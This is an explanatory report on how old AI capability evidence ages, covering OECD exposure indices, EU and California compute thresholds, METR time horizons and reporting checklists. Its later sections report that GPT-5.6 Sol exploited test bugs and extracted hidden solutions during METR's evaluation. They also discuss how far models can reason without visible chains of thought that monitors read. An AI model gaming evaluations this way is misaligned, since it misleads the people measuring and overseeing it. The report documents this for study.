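In May 2026 the OECD used the indicators to assess how AI may affect jobs over the next 5 to 10 years. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares the level of each ability an occupation requires with the level AI has reached. The result is an AI Capability Gap index, in which a low number means AI is close to meeting the job's requirements.

Suppose the index adds up the shortfalls, and a job needs level 4 in language, level 4 in problem solving, and nothing else that AI can't do. If AI is at level 3 in language and level 2 in problem solving, the job's gap is 1 + 2 = 3. Raising AI's problem-solving rating by one level would cut the gap to 2, even though the job had not changed.

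InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) gives the main results for about 900 occupations. Office and administrative jobs had the smallest gap, at 0.8, followed by production jobs at 2.0. The gap was 5.8 for both legal and teaching jobs, and largest for community and social service jobs, at 6.4. The OECD presents these numbers as potential exposure, not as a forecast of job losses.

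The OECD's 2025 report scheduled the first update of the ratings for the beginning of 2026, and *From PISA to AI* also said an update would come early that year. But in a *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* that received its first comments in February 2026, the OECD team was still asking for evidence to keep the beta version up to date. In September, a Council of Europe report described the indicators as "currently published in beta form".

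The exposure measure therefore probably uses the ratings from November 2024, although the OECD could have revised individual ratings without releasing a full new version, or the Council of Europe could have copied an old description. The OECD's abstract for the measure and its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, both refer to "current AI capabilities" without giving a date. They also call the measure "updateable", which is true but doesn't show whether anyone has updated it.

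If the ratings were unchanged, "current" meant AI from 18 months earlier. At the recent rate of progress, the frontier rises by about 21 ECI points in 18 months. The outlook's 5-to-10-year period would also have been 15% to 30% over when it was published.

The results are sensitive to the ratings of AI's abilities. In an OECD scenario reported by InvestmentNews, a rise of one level in AI's cognitive abilities would extend high exposure from clerical work to computing, mathematics, business and finance, as well as parts of management and the life sciences. With ratings from late 2026, some of that scenario might describe the present.

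### Exposure scores from 2023 in later research

Governments also rely on exposure scores that start from individual tasks. The best-known come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, led by a team at OpenAI. They took the tasks listed in the O\*NET database and asked people and GPT-4 whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. The usual version of the score is:

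- 1 if a language model alone could do this
- ½ if it would also need additional software or the ability to interpret images
- 0 if it couldn't

An occupation's score is a weighted average over its tasks. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half exposed.

The OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all use task-based frameworks of this kind, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026). That doesn't mean they reuse the 2023 numbers, but researchers have reused them directly. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) traced the numbers into studies from universities, companies and governments between 2024 and 2026. A 2025 Danish study used them to decide which occupations to track, and a 2026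 British study used them as one of four measures in an analysis of jobs, wages and hours.

The original paper listed the limits of its method, but Lund and colleagues found that later users don't always repeat them. They put the gap between GPT-4 and the frontier at 26% on the ECI, but percentages mean little on that scale. The difference is about 33 points, or more than two years of progress at the recent rate.

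Sometimes an old score is built into a newer measure. In 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic published a measure of how much people use Claude for each task in O\*NET. A task scores zero if it makes up less than 0.0025% of Claude's traffic. It also scores zero if its 2023 score was below ½. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), this applies to about 44% of tasks. If GPT-4 wrongly judged in 2023 that AI would never help with one of these tasks, the task still scores zero in the 2026 measure, however much people use Claude for it.

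Older measures persist too. The economists Felten, Raj and Seamans built a score from the abilities in which AI had made the most progress. The OECD paper *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* extended it to 23 countries. In a later version of the score, the average across occupations is always 0. That version can rank jobs but can't show that AI has become more capable, because an improvement that affected every job equally would leave all the scores unchanged. It therefore becomes outdated only when the order of the occupations changes.

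Even the estimates that Frey and Osborne first published in 2013 may still be useful. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Frank and colleagues that combined five sets of scores, including those from Frey and Osborne, Felten's team and Eloundou's team. No single set predicted unemployment risk well, but together the five explained 29.8% of the differences in that risk between occupations. The old scores evidently contain some information that newer ones lack, so age alone is a poor reason to discard them.

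### What newer exposure scores show

Newer scores don't simply show that AI affects more jobs. Mouchel and colleagues asked seven small open-weight models to rate all 18,796 task-occupation pairs in O\*NET. They gave the models a description of a modern system that can browse the web and use office software, along with recent news, research and details of each workplace. They produced two versions of the index, one based only on the models' ratings and the other adjusted to match observed use of Claude.

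The table shows how many US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. The first column lists the credit given to tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software or image understanding.

| Credit for such tasks | 2023 scores (millions of workers) | 2026 ratings (millions) | 2026 ratings adjusted to Claude use (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
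| 0.5 (usual) | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Both new versions count more exposed workers than the 2023 scores do if these tasks get no credit, and far fewer if they get full credit. In 2023, GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in this middle group, whereas the newer models put 12% to 24% there. Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot settle how much credit such tasks deserve, because the answer depends on how far unrealised potential should count as exposure today.

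The instructions to the models matter at least as much as the three years between the measurements. When Mouchel and colleagues left out the news, workplace details and step-by-step procedure, the same seven models put 69.0 million workers above 0.5 instead of 39.0 million. Lund and colleagues cite another study, in which Yin and colleagues applied the 2023 rubric with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 and found a 3.6-fold divergence in average exposure. Rerunning the old method with a newer model therefore does not necessarily give a better estimate.

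Scores for particular jobs also changed greatly, which the totals don't show. In the version adjusted to Claude use, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86. A government that used the scores to choose whom to retrain would pick quite different people depending on which version it used.

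Two recent measures disagree widely about legal work. The OECD's index places it among the occupations furthest from AI's abilities, while Mouchel and colleagues give it a fairly high average score of 0.60. The OECD compares AI with everything a job requires, including judgement and social understanding. The other index measures the share of working time spent on tasks AI could speed up. A lawyer can spend many hours on documents that AI could draft quickly and still need abilities that AI lacks.

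Licensing doesn't explain why the 2023 scores remain popular, since the new index is also free. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) suggests that people reuse existing datasets because they are convenient, standardised and already widely cited. Lund and colleagues blame poor coordination between researchers and policymakers. Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper tests them.

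### Old and new figures in one draft resolution

An official document can give dates for only some of its evidence. On 8 September 2026, a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly adopted a draft resolution on AI and work. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. The draft resolution calls on governments to invest in training, strengthen social protection and assess how AI systems affect workers before employers introduce them. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026) sets out the evidence behind the resolution.

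| Claim | Date of the source | How the document dates the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations at the highest risk of automation account for 27% of employment | 2023 | Only in a footnote |
| Employment has grown most in the occupations most exposed to AI | 2024 | Only in a footnote |
| Most employers in manufacturing and finance have seen no effect on workforce numbers "so far" | 2023 | Only in a footnote |
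| Generative AI didn't change staffing needs at 83% of small and medium-sized firms | 2025, from a 2024 survey | In the sentence |
| AI could raise US productivity growth by 0.4 to 0.9 points a year, or by 1.2 in an optimistic scenario | 2024, updated in 2026 | Describes the higher figure as a more recent update |

The footnotes are in Karamanli's explanatory memorandum. The resolution, which governments are more likely to read and quote, gives the 27% in the present tense and attributes it to the OECD without a year. The words "so far" are even more misleading, because they suggest that employers had seen no effect by September 2026, although the OECD had published their answers three years earlier.

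The claim about employment growth may also be out of date. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), Dominski and Lee built exposure scores that change as AI improves and compared them with US employment data. According to Lund and colleagues' summary, employment and working hours fell in highly exposed occupations between winter 2022–23 and winter 2024–25. These results are a good reason to put a date on the claim, but they don't refute the OECD's earlier finding, because the countries, periods and exposure scores differ, and other economic changes could explain part of the fall.

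The productivity estimate is the document's best example. Karamanli gives the older range, then the OECD's newer scenario, and explains that the newer one is based on faster adoption and more capable AI. A reader can see both the current estimate and how it has changed.

### The EU's compute threshold

Laws use old measurements differently, because the purpose of a law is to set which companies must follow which rules, not to describe AI accurately. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places additional duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

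A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations (the individual calculations a computer performs). A common approximation for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

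Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. GPT-4 was among the best models when negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, so the threshold roughly matched the frontier at the time.

The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act allows for both. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include its size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Commission can therefore take current capability into account, but someone there has to start the process.

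The Commission can also update the threshold and add benchmarks through a delegated act, a type of regulation that doesn't need a full new law (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025). The European Parliament and the national governments can object, but the act doesn't need their vote in favour. The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026 (*Beyond Training*, 2026).

### California's SB 53

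SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, counting both the original training run and later training such as fine-tuning. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties. This limits the heaviest obligations to companies that can afford them, but revenue doesn't measure what a model can do.

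Under the law as signed, the California Department of Technology has to review the evidence every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. The department can't change the threshold itself, so the legislature would have to pass an amendment. The EU's procedure is faster once officials decide to act, but California's review makes the question harder to overlook, because the department has to report even if it recommends no change.

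Both laws followed earlier attempts with similar thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 order by President Biden and a $100 million training-cost threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. A cost threshold can become outdated even faster, because chip and electricity prices change as well as training methods.

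### Why training compute becomes a worse guide

A fixed threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. As companies spend more on training, models that are no longer near the frontier cross it. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), governments intend to raise the 10^26 threshold so that it continues to cover only a few leading systems.

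Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount needed halves every year, a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train in 2024 could be matched in 2026 by one that took 0.75 × 10^25, which would fall below the EU's threshold. The Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep covering such models, but raise it to keep the rules limited to the most advanced ones. A more accurate measurement can't settle which to do, because that depends on whether the law should cover every model above a certain level of danger or only those at the frontier.

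Reasoning models add another problem because they improve their answers by using more computation after training. Extended thinking more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's score in Epoch AI's mathematics test, with no change in its training compute. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately, but only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. The second model's training compute would be well below both thresholds.

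*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a rough correction that counts both kinds of computation:

capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(run-time compute)

The weights a and b reflect how much each kind of compute contributes. If they were equal, a hundredfold increase at run time would make up for a hundredfold reduction in training, as in the example above. But the formula is hard to turn into law because run-time compute isn't a fixed property of a model. A user may spend a few cents on one question and hundreds of dollars on the next, and the developer can't know in advance which uses will need more compute.

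Developers can also build on earlier work. *Beyond Training* cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe how a company could get frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold, for example by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones or expanding a model it has already trained. Another method is distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger one's answers. Rules that count all earlier training would close some of these gaps, but regulators would need to know where each part of a model came from.

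None of the legal regimes that *Beyond Training* examines attaches any duty to run-time compute. The most detailed defence it cites of the EU's approach includes a method for updating the training threshold but leaves run-time compute as an open problem.

### Why legislators still choose it

Developers can calculate training compute before training starts, whereas they can test a finished model only afterward. A compute threshold therefore lets regulators require a risk assessment while there is still time to change the plan. Small companies far below the threshold also know that the additional duties don't apply to them, and they don't have to pay for tests to prove it.

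A capability test would measure something closer to what legislators care about, but a developer could dispute the questions, the prompts, the scoring and the choice of tools. The EU's own scientists are cautious about such tests. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) summarises a review of about 110 studies, which found that many benchmarks don't measure what their makers claim and are hard to keep up to date with new models. If the AI Act had named a benchmark and a passing score in 2024, the best models might have reached the maximum by now, and the Commission would have had to replace the test as well as the passing score.

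Compute figures are less objective than they look. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the regimes it examined had an independent technical way to check whether developers report their training compute accurately or disclose every training run. The figures are hard to dispute partly because outsiders rarely have the information needed to check them.

Public, stable evidence is still useful in law. A company can challenge its classification under a published rule, and a court can check whether officials applied the rule correctly. Classified US tests are probably more up to date, but a company's rivals, customers and critics can't examine them. Stability also helps with assessments, because officials can see a trend only if each edition uses the same scale.

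The OECD's indicators are better designed in this respect because the part that goes out of date is the part officials can replace most easily. Human abilities change slowly, so the five levels can stay in place while the OECD revises AI's position on them. The AI Act has the same advantage. It defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve, and the 10^25 figure is only a presumption that the Commission can change.

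But designing something for revision doesn't ensure that anyone revises it. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, explains that the International AI Safety Report began publishing interim updates because one edition a year was too slow. The OECD set a date for its first update and appears to have missed it. The Commission's threshold is unchanged, but that doesn't show whether officials reviewed it and decided it still worked or never reviewed it.

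## When does old evidence lead to a wrong conclusion?

Old evidence leads to a wrong conclusion only if AI has since passed the level of ability on which the decision depends. If AI couldn't do a job in 2024 and still can't, a government that relies on the 2024 evidence loses little, even if AI has improved a lot since. The risk depends partly on how fast the ability is improving.

### How far an old baseline falls behind

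METR publishes the best-known measurements of progress on software tasks. It times human experts on a set of tasks and then tests which of them a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The model itself usually works several times faster. METR estimates the horizon from a curve much like the one behind the ECI:

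chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's estimate as of October 2026 was that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 129 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158). At a steady pace, an old measurement is too low by a factor of:

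understatement = 2^(age of baseline / doubling time)

The median model in Iacono's collection was 281 days old. Over that time, the length of tasks the best models can do should grow by a factor of about 4.5, for example from two hours to about nine. GPT-4o was 21 months old when the Oxford study appeared, and over that period the factor is about 31.

| Doubling time | Baseline 281 days old | Baseline 21 months old |
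|---|---|---|
| 104 days | 6.5 times too low | 71 times too low |
| 129 days (METR's estimate) | 4.5 | 31 |
| 158 days | 3.4 | 16 |
| 210 days | 2.5 | 8 |

The pace hasn't been steady. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The factor for an old baseline therefore depends heavily on which period the growth rate comes from.

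The ECI rises by an average of about 14 points a year, which is about 11 points in 281 days and about 24 in 21 months. Actual gains can differ from this average. In Epoch AI data, the best score rose by 11.7 points in the 259 days between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, compared with 9.9 at the average rate.

### What the factor of 4.5 leaves out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, so the calculation can't show how much AI has improved at tasks such as giving medical advice.

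The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects old and new models equally cancels out in a comparison between them.

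Some errors don't cancel out when old and new models are compared. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) estimated that noise in the task lengths may inflate the newest models' horizons more than those of older models. Correcting for it might lower the newest models' horizons by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. If the old baseline stayed the same, a 30% reduction would shrink a 4.5-fold gap to about 3.2-fold.

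Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal improvements in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 5 minutes to 23 minutes may therefore take only a slightly better model, while going from one hour to four and a half hours takes a much better one.

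### The right growth rate with the wrong starting date

Knowing the growth rate doesn't help a forecaster who treats an old measurement as current. Suppose the forecaster reads that AI can do five-hour tasks and wants to know when it will be able to do 160-hour ones, about a month of full-time work. That takes five doublings, or 645 days at METR's rate. If the five-hour figure was already 281 days old, the real wait is only 364 days:

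error in forecast date = age of baseline

The doubling time doesn't appear in this formula. As long as the trend is steady, a forecaster with the right growth rate is late by exactly the age of the baseline, whether progress is fast or slow. The same is true of a forecast based on the ECI.

The growth rate may also be wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast from 14 January 2026 that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The forecast started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra, who had since joined METR, expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by December.

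The age of the baseline explains only a small part of Cotra's error. Opus 4.5 was seven weeks old at the time of the forecast. Cotra extended the long-run trend to get a little under 20 hours for the end of the year, then added some for a possible acceleration. With a doubling time of 129 days, five hours in mid-January would become about 33 hours by the end of December. Counting from the model's release in November would raise this to about 43 hours, so the growth rate mattered more than the starting date.

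The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But Cotra also had more direct evidence. Of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time.

Forecasters can also overestimate progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Someone who had assumed that older measurements must be far too low would have overestimated AI capabilities that summer.

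### Newer tests that changed the answer

Forecasting is a clear case of old evidence leading to a wrong conclusion. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that they led by 0.26 points, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. Anyone who cited the 2025 result in summer 2026 as evidence that professionals were clearly better would have been wrong. The questions were different and the bots' software may have improved along with the models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of newer models. But for someone deciding whether to use a bot, the reason for the improvement matters less than the result.

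An organisation that rejected AI because GPT-4o scored only 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified would have had good reason to reconsider when GPT-5 scored 74.9%, even though the test set-up had changed.

Smaller updates can matter too. Iacono lists the gains OpenAI reported between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, released eleven weeks apart. The gains ranged from 5.8 points on Agents' Last Exam to 15.1 points on OSWorld 2.0. A company's own figures may overstate its new model's improvement, but gains of that size could change which product ranks first.

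The clearest example of a repeated test measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning, which matters for safety because monitors often rely on reading that reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% time horizon of about three minutes for models such as GPT-5.5, based on 43 benchmarks. The horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019, and the researchers' median forecast was that it could pass seven minutes by 2028.

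The researchers then ran the same tasks on GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The original study used data up to April 2026, and a full year of growth at the earlier trend would have raised the horizon to only six minutes. So a forecast can start from a recent baseline and allow for progress, yet still be much too low if a new model breaks the trend. The size of the jump is unclear because GPT-6 Astra came close to saturating the tasks.

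### Where the old answer still held

METR's later tests support an older, less flattering conclusion about AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new results on abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

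An analyst who relied on older evidence that AI was poor at open-ended research would therefore still have been right about these tasks. This is probably because developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. That method works best when software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success may take years to become clear.

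These results support the old conclusion, but they don't show that models have stopped improving at judgement. A model could have become much better at designing evaluations without producing one that METR would use, and Newsroom America doesn't give older models' scores on the same tasks.

Re-tests are too rare to show how often old conclusions survive. Iacono found only three clear ones among 40 studies. People are probably also more likely to hear about a re-test that overturns a result than about one that confirms it.

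### Do negative findings come from older models?

People who complain about outdated evidence often assume that it makes AI look worse than it is. One possible reason is that negative findings come disproportionately from old models. Gringras and Salahshoor tested this on 12,660 papers by comparing the capability gaps of papers with negative and positive findings. They adjusted for field, year and journal:

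difference = average gap for negative findings − average gap for positive findings

The result was −0.29 ECI points (95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20), where a positive number would mean that the negative papers tested models further behind the frontier. The interval includes zero, so the result does not show a difference. Even the top of the interval, 0.20 points, corresponds to only about five days of progress at the recent rate.

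A simpler analysis that didn't adjust for differences between journals gave −0.77 points, with an interval from −1.27 to −0.28. If anything, the negative papers in that analysis had tested slightly newer or stronger models relative to the frontier. The adjusted analysis is a fairer comparison because journals differ in how slowly they publish and what kinds of results they accept.

The test depends on software that sorted the papers' conclusions into four categories. The software's agreement with the human-checked labels was 0.723, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This was slightly below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set. If the software made different mistakes on papers about older models than on other papers, the true difference could be larger or smaller.

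The result counts against the idea that researchers get negative findings mainly because they test worse models than their colleagues do. But even if researchers with positive and negative findings tested equally old models, re-testing with a newer model could still overturn many of the negative findings.

An old finding that AI can't do something is more likely to be wrong today than an equally old finding that it can. A much better model can almost certainly pass an exam that GPT-4 could pass, and it may also pass one that GPT-4 failed. A positive finding can still understate what AI can do, for instance if the exam score has since risen from 80% to 95%, but it remains true that AI can pass the exam.

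Old test scores tend to understate what AI can do because models improve. A test in which an old model failed to carry out a cyberattack, for example, makes AI look both less capable and less dangerous than it is. Old evidence can also overstate the benefits of AI if people apply it to the wrong tasks, as salespeople did with GitHub's 55% speedup.

### The case for older evidence

People often use a model other than the best one available. In the Epoch AI data, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, while GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster and cheaper model that came out two weeks later, scores 143.6. The 18-point difference equals more than 15 months of progress at the frontier. GPT-5.5 Instant scores about the same as o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. A test of o1 could therefore give a better idea of what a typical user got in May 2026 than a test of GPT-5.5 Pro.

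This is a good argument against judging all evidence by its distance from the frontier, but it gives weaker support for keeping old results, because researchers could test GPT-5.5 Instant itself. That model is also almost 15 points ahead of GPT-4o, so the argument does little to justify relying on the scores in the Oxford study.

Some users also need more reliability than a 50% success rate. Metavert reports that models with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours or more had an 80% horizon of only three to four hours. A business that needs work to be right four times out of five can hand over tasks only about a quarter as long. At METR's doubling time, horizons take about eight and a half months to grow fourfold, so a 50% horizon from the previous year might, by coincidence, be a better guide for that business than the latest one.

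AI's effects at work also lag behind its test scores. METR gives several reasons why a model that can do eight-hour tasks can't automate every job. Its timings come from skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who already knows the work would finish sooner. Real jobs also involve other people and goals that software can't score. METR found that AI performance falls substantially when reviewers judge the work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. And if new code has to wait for a colleague's review, a better coding model may barely change how much software a company releases. An old study of the company's output can then still be roughly right after test scores from the same period have become useless.

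New scores can also be too high. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its time horizon depended heavily on how METR dealt with cheating. The model had exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. The Decoder reports that the estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, and that METR considered none of them reliable. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, so the account is unlikely to exaggerate the problem.

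The higher estimate is about 24 times the lower one. At METR's doubling time, progress by that factor would take about 19 months, so the decision about how to count cheating mattered as much as using a baseline that old. Earlier models cheated too. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco make a more general version of this argument. They compare AI benchmarks to school exams that lead teachers to teach to the test, and argue that the problem is worse in AI because benchmarks can feed directly into training. On this view, a higher score may show only that a model has become better at the benchmark.

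Training on public test tasks can inflate a model's score, but it probably doesn't explain most of the improvement in METR's results. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, and when METR left out the public ones, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6 was an exception. Its horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven, which is still longer than its predecessor's roughly five hours. Anthropic said that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspected that the model was very good at a few of them. Models can also exploit bugs in private tasks, so this check can't establish how much cheating has inflated the scores.

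Findings about people can stay accurate longer than any of these scores. A faster model could eliminate the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in their 2025 trial without making programmers better at judging their own speed.

### When age matters most

Age matters most when the old measurement is a little below the level a decision depends on. Suppose an official wants to know whether AI has a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person eight hours. At METR's rate, a baseline that is 281 days old leads to the wrong answer if it lies between about 1.8 and eight hours. If the baseline was ten minutes, the current figure would be about 45 minutes and the official would still be right to say no, while a ten-hour baseline would already have supported a yes.

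For a baseline 21 months old, the range of task lengths that leads to a wrong conclusion starts at about 15 minutes. An analyst with evidence that old can't safely rule out that current models can do day-long tasks, even if the tested model struggled with half-hour ones. A similar result from a recent baseline would be a good reason to rule that out.

How long an estimate stays in use also matters. If a committee adopts a figure that is 281 days old and relies on it for a year, the figure will be 646 days old by the end. On a steady trend, the understatement would grow from 4.5-fold to about 32-fold. This is a bigger concern for a law or a five-year jobs forecast than for a purchasing decision reviewed every month.

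Some fields have older evidence than others. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, the median gap was 3.09 ECI points for papers on scientific reasoning but 12.63 for papers on education. At the recent rate of progress, those gaps equal less than three months and almost eleven months. A school deciding whether AI can mark essays therefore has more reason to check the age of the model tested than a laboratory reading about scientific reasoning. The median gap was largest, at 29 points, among the 983 papers from 2025 and 2026 that apparently tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, although many of these gave the model's name only as "ChatGPT" and may have used a better one.

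A test's age hardly matters when the question is about the model it tested. If a patient sues over advice that GPT-4o gave in 2024, a test of GPT-4o from that year is better evidence than any test of its successors.

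## What keeps capability estimates current?

The surest way to keep a capability estimate current is to keep measuring. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this for general AI ability, and anyone can use its results for free. There is no such index for narrower questions, such as whether chatbots give patients good advice. For those, researchers have proposed better reporting, short re-tests and review dates. These proposals look sensible, but nobody has yet measured how much they help.

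### What a paper should disclose

The cheapest remedy is for researchers to write down what they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI:

| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| The model | 1. Exact version (core); 2. Provider and means of access; 3. Dates of the tests |
| The choice of model | 4. Its tier within the family, and why the researchers chose it; 5. Whether the claim is about the frontier, a model in everyday use or one tier (core); 6. What they compared it with |
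| The settings | 7. Reasoning mode on or off (core); 8. Reasoning effort; 9. Tools and search; 10. Supporting software; 11. Prompts |
| The results | 12. Sampling settings and number of runs; 13. Whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

The three core items would take about 500 characters, or two sentences. Under the proposal, a journal would reject any paper missing one of them before peer review. Item 5 is the least familiar. A paper that tested GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap model, would pass it if the result were presented as a finding about a model in everyday use, but not as a finding about the frontier.

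The core items don't include the test date, even though more than 80% of full texts leave it out and the model version shows only the earliest date the test could have taken place. A companion document for journals instead treats the model version and test date as the two essentials, and the two sets of rules have not yet been reconciled. The companion's rule would better help readers tell how old a result is, while the core items would do more to stop abstracts from turning one model's score into a claim about AI.

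Iacono proposes a similar list called Model Facts, which adds details such as the region, the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and the cost. It is one of six practices:

1. Say what kind of claim the paper makes, since a ranking ages faster than a finding about people.
2. Publish the Model Facts.
3. When a journal accepts the paper, add a note on newer models and which conclusions they might affect.
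4. Plan a small re-test in advance for claims that are important and likely to change.
5. Leave the original analysis alone and publish the re-test as a dated addition.
6. Set a date or event for the next review, and report each result with its model and date.

An invented study of medical advice could cover the core of VERSIO-AI and most of Iacono's practices in one paragraph:

> We tested gpt-5.4-mini through OpenAI's API from 6 to 10 April 2026, with reasoning on and no tools or web search. We chose a model that small clinics can afford, so our results don't show what the best AI can do. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July. In September we gave GPT-5.6 Luna 40 of our 400 cases, which we had picked at random before the study. It chose the right course of action in 31, compared with 22 for the original model. We will review our conclusion by March 2027.

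Iacono's own audit includes a statement like this. It lists two Google models released in the ten days after the data cutoff, explains why they don't affect the findings, and sets a review for July 2027 at the latest. The audit also shows a limit of disclosure, since Iacono used ChatGPT throughout the project but couldn't report the exact version because the product doesn't show it.

Experience in medicine suggests that a checklist isn't enough without enforcement. Under CONSORT-AI, a reporting standard for trials of AI, researchers have been expected to state the system's version since 2020. But in an audit by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, half of the randomised trials that named a language model gave no version or similar detail in the title or abstract. The medical standards also don't cover the most common kind of study, in which researchers put questions to an existing chatbot.

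Readers can do some of the checking themselves with FrontierLag, a free web tool from Gringras and Salahshoor. A reader enters a paper's DOI, its permanent identifier, and the tool estimates how far the tested model was behind the frontier, lists the settings the paper left out and shows whether the abstract makes a class-level claim. It also looks up papers that were not in the audit. Most papers give no test date, so the estimated lag will often depend on an assumed date.

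The two researchers plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028. If the gap has shrunk by then, they would need a separate study to find out whether better reporting was the reason.

### Short re-tests

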